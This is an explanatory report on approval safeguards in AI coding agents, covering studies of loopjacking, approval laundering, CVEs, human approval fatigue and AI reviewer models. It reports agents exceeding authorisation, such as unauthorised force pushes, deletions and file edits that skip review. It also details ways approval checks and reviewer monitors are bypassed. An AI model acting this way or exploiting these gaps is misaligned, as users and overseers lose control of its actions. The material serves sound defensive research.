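A test of approval binding has to say when the action that runs counts as the one the person approved. Let *A* be the action as the person saw and approved it, and let *D*(*A*) be their decision. Let *B* be the action that the harness is about to run. Kumar's rule can then be written as follows:

*D*(*A*) may release *B* only if *B* is materially equivalent to *A* and *D*(*A*) is still valid for the current person, task and scope.

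If either part fails, the harness has to refuse *B* or ask again.

Two actions are materially equivalent if no difference between them affects what the person authorised. A change in formatting doesn't matter, but a change in the amount or recipient of a payment does. In Kumar's test, *A* and *B* used the same payment tool within the same task, so a harness that checked only the tool's name, or only that someone had approved the task, would have let *B* through.

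An approval should apply only to the person, task and scope it was given for, even when the action that runs is identical to the one approved. If an administrator approves one payment of 20 units to a vendor, that approval shouldn't release the same payment again a month later. An administrator can still approve a whole job at once if the request makes this clear.

The comparison also has to come late, because after the approval, software may fill in default values, expand abbreviations or work out which file a name refers to, and any of these steps can change the action. Kumar therefore puts the check immediately before execution, after every step that an attacker could influence. Kumar credits the rule to earlier research and adds a test of whether released products follow it.

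### Loopjacking

Kumar uses "loopjacking" to mean that a person approves *A* and the product uses that decision to run a materially different *B*. In one variant, *B* is already in place when the person answers, but the request leaves out or misstates part of it. GhostApproval fits this variant in cases where the user approved an edit under a link's name. In the other variant, the request is accurate, but someone replaces *A* with *B* before the product acts on the approval.

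A case has to meet six conditions to count:

- A person, or a separate approving role, approves what they understand as *A*.
- *B* differs from *A* in a way that matters for authorisation.
- An attacker can cause the mismatch by a realistic route.
- The product's own code uses the decision to release *B*.
- The test records the exact action that ran, since a status message or a model's statement isn't enough.
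- The attacker could not have achieved the same result without the approval.

This definition leaves out several attacks that also defeat the approval step. The Copilot attack doesn't count because it turned off approval requests, so nobody approved anything. The definition also excludes forging an approval and persuading someone to approve a harmful action that the request shows in full.

Kumar used AgentOS, a server for running agents built with the Agno framework, to test the variant in which the request is accurate. One user could start a payment task but needed an administrator to approve the payment. After the approval, AgentOS checked that the task had no approval outstanding but did not compare the payment's current arguments with the approved ones.

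Seven releases, from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9, had this fault. Each made the larger payment in all five attack trials and the original payment in all five trials without an attack. Each also blocked all three attempts to make the larger payment without approval, a result needed to show that the attack depended on the administrator's decision. Version 2.5.5 was hardly safer, but Kumar excluded it because it let the user make the larger payment without any approval.

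When Kumar added the missing comparison to a test version of AgentOS, it rejected the changed payment and still made the approved one. As of 10 September 2026, Kumar knew of no Agno release with a fix.

LangGraph Agent Server, another system for running agents, failed only when the organisation let the person who requested a payment edit the pending task but reserved approval for someone else. The server then acted on the task's current contents without comparing them with what the approver had read. Kumar reproduced this in 12 releases, from 0.7.5 to 0.14.0, and found no fix from the vendor. An organisation can prevent it with a supported policy that lets only the approver edit the pending task. Kumar tested only the version that keeps its data in memory, because the production version required a licence key.

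OpenClaw is an agent that can send commands to another computer. In version 2026.2.23, the approval request showed only part of a command, but OpenClaw ran all of it in three trials out of three. Version 2026.2.24 checks the complete command and rejected the mismatch every time. A later OpenClaw advisory describes what appears to be the same flaw but dates the fix to May. Kumar treats that advisory as a duplicate because the May releases already contained the February fix.

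The remaining product, the OpenAI Agents SDK, kept the binding. This kit for building agents can pause for approval, save its state and resume later, and it records the exact call that the person approved. When Kumar changed the call in the saved state, the SDK stopped with an error and nothing ran, in all three trials on each of two versions, 0.22.0 and 0.22.2. Unchanged calls ran normally. A long pause between approval and execution therefore doesn't cause the fault by itself. The result covers approvals of single calls, but not a standing instruction to approve everything or an attacker who can rewrite all the saved records.

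Kumar picked these four products because they handle approval in different ways, so three failures out of four can't be used to estimate how common the fault is among agents in general, and Kumar gives no such estimate. Nobody else has reproduced the results. The study also did not test how people respond to approval requests, because a script approved each one after the test had recorded what it showed.

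The tests used fixed stand-ins for the language model because the fault is in the software around it, so a model that resists prompt injection would not have protected the payment. In the Agno and LangGraph tests, the attacker was a user with limited rights, and the attack did not use planted text. Planted text could have the same effect if it misled an agent that was allowed to change a pending action, but Kumar did not test this.

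It can also be unclear who must check that the action that runs is the one that was approved. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets a task wait for authorisation and advises agents to keep accepting messages about it in the meantime. It now includes a section explaining that the waiting state does not itself grant permission. Whoever builds or extends the system has to define what the person authorised and check the task against that when it resumes.

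### An approved command with an unapproved effect

Comparing the arguments would have stopped the changed payment. This check helps less when the command stays the same but its effect depends on something else on the computer. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft from September, examines this problem in Claude Code.

In one scenario, a rule let the agent run one exact command, which committed its work in Git with the message "wip" (work in progress). The project had a Git hook that added every changed file to a commit just before Git recorded it, which Wang describes as a common convention. Wang also left an unfinished edit in a notes file unrelated to the agent's task. The approved commit included that edit in nine of 20 runs (45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 66%).

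The other eleven runs failed. In ten of them, the agent tried a more careful commit that named only particular files, and Claude Code blocked it because the command's text didn't match the rule. Oddly, the same rule allowed the broader commit that included the notes. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit.

Wang's formal definition separates two ways an action can exceed a permission. Let *G* be the permission a person grants and *c* a later call by the agent. *D*<sub>G</sub>(*c*) is true if the call fits the permission. *E*(*c*, *σ*) is the set of effects the call has when the computer is in state *σ*, which includes its hooks and installed programs. Perm<sub>G</sub>(*c*) is the set of effects the permission allows. The binding fails if the harness runs *c* without asking again and either *D*<sub>G</sub>(*c*) is false or *E*(*c*, *σ*) ⊄ Perm<sub>G</sub>(*c*).

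In eight of the nine successful runs, the agent issued exactly the approved command, so the call matched the permission but its effects went beyond it. In the ninth, the agent added a harmless status check to the command, and Claude Code allowed that too. Kumar's rule covers such cases in principle, because Kumar counts anything in the environment that can change the effect as part of the action, but a harness that compares only the text of two commands will find no difference. Wang's own prototype defence, Approval Token, had the same weakness.

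The study covers six types of failure, with 19 or 20 valid runs per scenario. Wang tested one type, "tool", in two ways. The subagent in the delegation row is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job.

| Type | What happened beyond the approval | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the rule didn't mention | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
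| Argument | An approved commit included an unrelated edit | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A stored rule applied in a later session | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Tool (another tool) | The agent tried to reach the network through a tool that the rule didn't cover | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Tool (same name) | The approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A subagent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
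| Semantic | The command's description left out the name of the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

These rates depend on what each approval is supposed to mean, which Wang decided without asking any developers. The result for stored rules is the least surprising, because people save a rule so that it will apply later. Wang also wrote the rule into the settings beforehand instead of saving it in one session and using it in another. A similar objection applies to the scope result, because a developer who lets an agent run a project's tests may well expect those tests to read other files.

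The commit and the substituted program are stronger examples because few developers would think they had agreed to either effect. In one run with the substituted program, the model declined to write to a file, reasoning that doing so would misuse its permission to read. But the program had already changed the file during the read, which the model considered safe.

The zero in the table is a point in Claude Code's favour. When the agent had permission to fetch pages from one website, Claude Code still blocked every attempt to reach the network through the terminal. The low figure for misleading descriptions is harder to interpret, because Wang's software only checked whether the description contained the file's name. A description could pass this check and still mislead a reader.

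Wang planted no instructions for the model in any scenario. The agent was doing an ordinary task, and the failures came from how the harness applied the permission. Making models more resistant to prompt injection would therefore not remove these gaps. An attacker who could change a hook, a test script or an installed program would not have to mislead the model, and could wait for it to run an approved command.

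The rates don't show how often such an attack would succeed, and Wang warns against using them to predict how often the failures happen elsewhere. Wang built each environment so that the failure could occur, and without the hook the same commit would have left the notes out. An attacker would also need a way to make the change. Git doesn't normally copy hooks when someone downloads a project, for example, although the earlier Cursor flaw let an injected agent write them.

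The study has other limitations. It covers one version of one product with one model. Nobody approved a request during the runs, because Wang supplied every permission as a stored rule. Claude Code also loaded a summary of a previous session and instructions from installed plugins into all 138 runs, so the runs were not fully independent. The confidence intervals assume independence, so they may be too narrow.

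Wang also corrected the scoring during the study. The original software counted a run as a failure if Claude Code had refused any call, even when another call had already read the forbidden file. The correction raised the scope result from 16 runs to 20. Wang found the mistake by reviewing a sample of runs by hand, but the software's verdict appeared beside the evidence, so the review was not blind.

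### The October 2026 advisories

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a report for the German site KIberblick, collects five security advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026 for coding agents and a kit for building them. Mistral Vibe and Roo Code checked one version of a command and ran another. The Claude Agent SDK passed on a value without checking it. Junie CLI and ZCode had no approval step to bypass.

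| Product | CVE | Severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | CVE-2026-109429 | 8.8 | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2026-110202 | 8.8 | None |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | CVE-2026-96620 | Critical | 0.2.121 |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | CVE-2026-111091 | 7.8 | 26.8.3 |
| Z.ai ZCode | CVE-2026-88755 | 7.8 | Unclear |

Mistral Vibe breaks each command into parts to decide whether to run it without asking the user for approval. The shell, which runs the command, then interprets the text again. Vibe's check could treat text as plain data when the shell would turn it into a second command. The shell then ran both commands, although the user had allowed only the harmless one that Vibe recognised. Mistral released the fix on 12 September, a month before the advisory.

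Roo Code removes part of a command before comparing it with the user's allow rules, and it could remove so much that the command it approved differed from the one the shell ran. The flaw matters only if the user has turned on auto-approval for commands, but then text planted in a project file is enough to exploit it. Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so Cornelißen advises remaining users to switch to a maintained agent.

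Both flaws come from trying to predict how a shell will read a command, which is difficult because shells offer many ways to write the same thing. In a statement included in *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), by the security company HiddenLayer, Cursor called its list of allowed commands "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox instead. HiddenLayer also lists a separate Mistral Vibe flaw from September 2026, CVE-2026-87988. Vibe automatically approved 31 commands without checking which files they would open, so they could reach files outside the project.

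The Claude Agent SDK lets developers build applications on Claude Code. When an application resumed an earlier session, the SDK passed the session's ID to Claude Code's command-line program without checking it. A specially written ID could act as an extra option and start an attacker's program as a tool server. This could bypass the SDK's permission controls, according to Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report.

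Despite its critical rating, the flaw affected only applications that accepted session IDs from untrusted users, for example through a web form, and not those that created and stored their own IDs. Anthropic had fixed it on 17 July, three months before the advisory.

Junie CLI could run code through an untrusted project's tool-server list, though JetBrains gave few details. ZCode connected to every server on a project's list as soon as the user opened the folder. Cornelißen contrasts them with Claude Code, which asks before using a project's tool servers. But Claude Code can't ask when it runs without a user present, as in automated jobs and sessions started through the Agent SDK. According to its documentation, it then loads the project's servers without approval. Teams that run it automatically on strangers' code therefore lose the protection an individual developer would have.

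## How often do people catch a dangerous request?

Even if a harness shows the right action and runs exactly what the user approves, an attack still succeeds if the user says yes. In an experiment Anthropic published on 7 August 2026, only about one in seven people refused a clearly dangerous command.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but were not told which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

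The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic's reviewer model, which allows or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 137 that testers had refused and 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have stopped only six more commands than the model did alone, leaving 110 that neither stopped.

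Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed level. Security researchers call this kind of decline approval fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, part of the decline could come from differences between people, since testers who approve quickly get through more requests.

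The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but there are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result while announcing that the reviewer model would become the default for most of its subscribers, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic also describes the participants as professional testers in the announcement but as developers in the chart's caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a terminal might read a dangerous command carefully and still not recognise it.

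The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving. Developers at work may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care, and a real attacker would try to make the command look routine. The true rate for developers facing an attack could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer model. These users were doing their own work, but they chose which mode to use and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of job. Flagged sessions are unusual, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

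### One hostile request, early and late

Suppose the planted README from earlier leads an agent to propose uploading the developer's passwords, and the developer behaves like Anthropic's testers. Early in the session, the developer would stop 17 out of 100 such requests and approve the other 83. After 50 requests, the developer would stop five out of 100 and approve 95.

An attack that needs two approvals is somewhat harder. If all developers were equally likely to catch a dangerous request and judged each one independently, both requests would pass 0.83² ≈ 69% of the time early on and 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time later. But if a few careful people catch nearly all of them, someone who approves the first request will almost certainly approve the second, and the figures stay close to 83% and 95%. The experiment can't show which is true because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

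In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic said that replacing manual approval with its reviewer model was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. The average from the August experiment doesn't contradict that.

These probabilities apply only once the agent has proposed the harmful action. In the public contest described earlier, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded about 0.5% of the time. If approval had been the only other safeguard, it would have lowered that rate to about 0.42% early in a session and 0.48% late in one. In this example, the model's own resistance provides nearly all of the protection.

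### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and in an August post that they approved 97%. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many people click without reading, noting that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a job.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless and users should approve them. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that a user refuses, and *f* the share of safe requests that the user refuses for some other reason. The approval rate is then:

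(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

When dangerous requests are rare, a user's approval rate reveals little about whether the user catches them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user refuses 3% of the safe ones, the user approves 96.9% of all requests if they catch every dangerous one and 97.0% if they catch none.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. The 39% shows that users push back when they have a reason, but not how many commands they should have refused. The rise from 93% to 97% could be due to users paying less attention, newer models making better proposals, or a change in which users still receive requests. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew that every inserted command was dangerous.

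Many users have also reduced the number of requests they receive. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for terminal commands. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which lets the agent do almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests. The 97% figure excludes every action that ran without a request.

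### What developers say they do

Many developers believe they are more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval requests. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

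The 47.7% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things in different people. A developer can read a request carefully and still misjudge it, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be unusually interested in them. Attention also seems to depend on the request, since 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's dangerous commands should have attracted closer attention if the testers recognised what the commands did.

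A larger survey found that developers who carefully review an agent's code don't reliably review its actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these users, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

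Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful about approvals either. Of this group, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more freely, but they still found a difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less, so riskier setups may get less scrutiny.

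### Experiments by other researchers

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has misled their agent. Each of the 303 participants used an agent for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing travel options. In every task, the attack had corrupted something the agent read, remembered or did. For example, a hidden note in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong candidate.

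Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% could correctly explain it. Participants rated a task involving a medical report as the most serious of the nine but noticed the attack on it only 7.3% of the time. Computing professionals did slightly worse than other participants.

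This study measured whether people noticed bad results, while Anthropic measured whether they refused a command, so the two low figures aren't estimates of the same rate. In both cases, the participants were concentrating on another task when the problem appeared.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

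Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain the higher rate. More than a third of the actions were outside the task, so participants had good reason to keep checking. The requests described each action in plain language, and there were too few of them to cause much fatigue. The actions also varied in how objectionable they were. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have noticed that an action was outside the task and wanted it anyway, so 59.6% may understate how many of these actions they noticed.

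A visible sign of trouble also helps people catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake caused the automatic checks to fail, participants readily found it. When the checks passed, they often missed it and remained highly confident. A dangerous approval request usually resembles the second case, because it looks like the requests before it and nothing has gone wrong yet.

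### When nobody asked, and when the request didn't help

Experiments measure how people respond to a request, but many real failures happen without one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. These include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. Most involved no attacker, and prompt injection contributed to only 21.

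The approval process was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on auto-approval. In 31, the user received a request that didn't give enough information to judge the action. Six reports fall into both groups. In a typical uninformative request, the agent asks to run a project's setup script without showing what the script contains.

The two groups need different remedies. In the 80 cases, users had agreed in advance to every action, so more careful reading would not have prevented the damage. Zhong and colleagues argue that people do this to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In the 31 cases, the user could have refused, but carefully reading the request alone might not have revealed the problem.

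Counts from public collections of incidents can't show how often approval works. These collections contain many failures and few successes, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has little to report.

### Would fewer requests help?

People can pay less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, an effect known as habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues that examined responses to repeated warnings using brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation.

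Reviews of agents' code show a similar trend over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But some of the extra trust could have been justified, because the agents may have improved and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

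Asking people to approve fewer actions didn't improve their decisions in Yan's study. In one version, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18 requests.

Another group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or make the agent ask every time. These participants received 10.9 requests on average but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. Yan assigned some later participants to this group without randomising, so the groups may not be fully comparable.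 The study also included only 18 actions, so it can't show whether fewer requests would help someone who normally answers hundreds.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated the approval step. Raising the severity level at which an agent had to ask a person cut the number of requests by about a third, with little change in harm. More reviewer fatigue led to more harm, but the simulation's assumptions about fatigue determine that result. The study is therefore better evidence about where to set the threshold than about how people behave.

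### Would clearer requests help?

Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which the presentation of browser warnings and security dialogs affected how users responded. They also cite research in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. A clearer request may help with both problems, but only if the person can use the information in it.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. People noticed 8.6% of attacks with a disclaimer at the start, 20% with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. The alert helped most when the result was easy to check. It raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task that required comparing detailed options.

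These gains are less certain than they look because the paper reports inconsistent group sizes. Its methods section lists about 100 people for each warning, but its results section lists 183, 60 and 60. The alert also had an advantage over an ordinary approval request because it appeared only when something was wrong. To show such an alert, a harness would first have to detect the attack. People who missed an attack despite the warnings often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

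Showing people something concrete to check may work better than telling them to be careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. These developers may just be more careful in general, and a survey can't show that inspecting the changes caused the difference.

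Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sends the user fewer requests and provides more information. It asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, but holds back changes to files until the user has seen a list of what the agent actually altered. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. That result doesn't establish that people would catch more harmful changes in the list, and a long list could become as tiresome to read as repeated requests.

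## Can a model replace the person who approves?

The reviewer model that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that sends risky actions to a second model for approval instead of to the user. Auto mode is the best documented system of its kind, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and outside researchers have tested it. In some of those tests, it missed most of the actions it should have stopped.

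### Which actions reach the reviewer?

Many of Claude Code's actions skip the reviewer. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers. The first covers read-only actions, such as searching files, and anything that matches the user's allow rules. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which also skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them with Git. Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the reviewer, including terminal commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

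Auto mode ignores allow rules that cover a whole programming language. Anthropic's current documentation lists further exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the reviewer even if the files are inside the project. Claude Code still asks the user to approve any command they have told it always to ask about, and the agent's first attempt to read a file outside the project.

### What the reviewer reads

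In the original design, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so the agent could not argue for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had already agreed to it. It also removed tool outputs, since planted text usually arrives through them.

Suppose again that a README tells the agent to upload the developer's passwords. The reviewer receives the developer's request to set up the project and the command that would send the passwords, but not the README. It can block the command because nothing in the request calls for it.

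Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool outputs, it can't check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling a particular job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. But when Anthropic added these, the reviewer did worse on a set of actions that went further than the user had authorised. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

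The reviewer now also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions for Claude) and some facts that the harness collects itself. For instance, if a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

The agent still has to read tool outputs, so a separate scan first checks them for planted instructions. If the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent but leaves the text in place. To succeed, an attack has to mislead the agent despite the scan and then produce an action that the reviewer allows.

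Subagents need extra checks because they receive their tasks from the main agent, and the reviewer could mistake those tasks for the user's own requests. In Claude Code, the reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts and checks the subagent's work when it finishes.

### Two stages

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. If it objects, it examines the same material again in the second stage, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured both arrangements on three sets of actions.

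| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

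### When does the user get control back?

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the reviewer returns no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

In March, an automated run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the run continues without the blocked action. This gives an agent misled by planted text more chances to propose something the reviewer allows.

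Users can lift many blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, but they have to name the specific action. To allow a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, they have to name the branch as well. Since the summer, the reviewer has had instructions never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

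A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, which may remove the message containing the limit. Anthropic recommends a stored rule for anything the agent must never do.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the reviewer could allow a risky action if the user's intent was unclear.

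On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. According to the current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283. Anthropic warns on the same page that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

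### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

OpenAI added a comparable feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer mainly handles requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach the network or write outside the permitted folders. It also handles calls to external tools that would otherwise need the user's approval.

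*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, which Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. It can also look up missing information. This lets it check where a job number came from, but it may also read text that an attacker planted. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

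In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for injections fell to 90.2% when it included those that deleted or altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They don't say how many cases they tested.

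### What would happen in 10,000 actions?

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 actions through Anthropic's reviewer and ten of them go further than the user wanted. The real share isn't public, so ten is an assumption. At Anthropic's error rates, the reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 ordinary actions. It would stop about eight of the other ten and miss about two, so only about one block in six would be justified. If 100 of the actions went too far, the reviewer would miss 17 of them, and about two-thirds of its blocks would be justified.

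With ten bad actions, the first stage alone would raise about 850 false alarms instead of 40, and miss about one fewer bad action. Few people would keep using a tool that interrupted them so often, and the purpose of auto mode is to avoid needless interruptions.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force push.

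This rate doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. The agents in those 52 cases were trying to help, while an attacker can choose an action that looks harmless and try another if the first fails. However, an injected action often has nothing to do with the user's request, so the reviewer has less reason to assume the user consented. Both companies' reviewers did better on synthetic data-theft attempts than on actions that went too far, which fits this explanation. But a fixed set of synthetic attacks can't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the reviewer.

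### The test with vague instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests whose limits were unclear. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items the job could affect and how much damage a mistake could do.

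Claude Code then carried out the jobs, making 253 changes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that Claude Opus judged whether the user had authorised each change, and that people checked its judgements. Of the 142 changes judged unauthorised, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8–87.4%).

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 changes were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were unauthorised file edits. The reviewer examined the other 91 unauthorised changes and allowed 64 of them (70.3%).

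That is still about four times Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work they tested. They deliberately placed items that the agent was allowed to change beside similar ones that it wasn't, so the reviewer had to work out where the user's permission ended. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Because people had noticed these actions, they were probably more obvious than average.

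The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the authorised changes it examined, compared with 0.4% of Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Making it stricter would also have stopped more legitimate work. The 81% is a good reason to name the exact targets when asking an agent to delete or restart things on a shared system, but it isn't an estimate for everyday coding. It doesn't measure prompt injection either, because the test included no attacker.

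### When the command doesn't reveal the harm

A reviewer can also understand the user's request perfectly and still miss what a command will do. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but each project defines "clean" for itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the agent proposes this command. In one, the command deletes only build files, while in the other it also deletes the source code and its Git history. A reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

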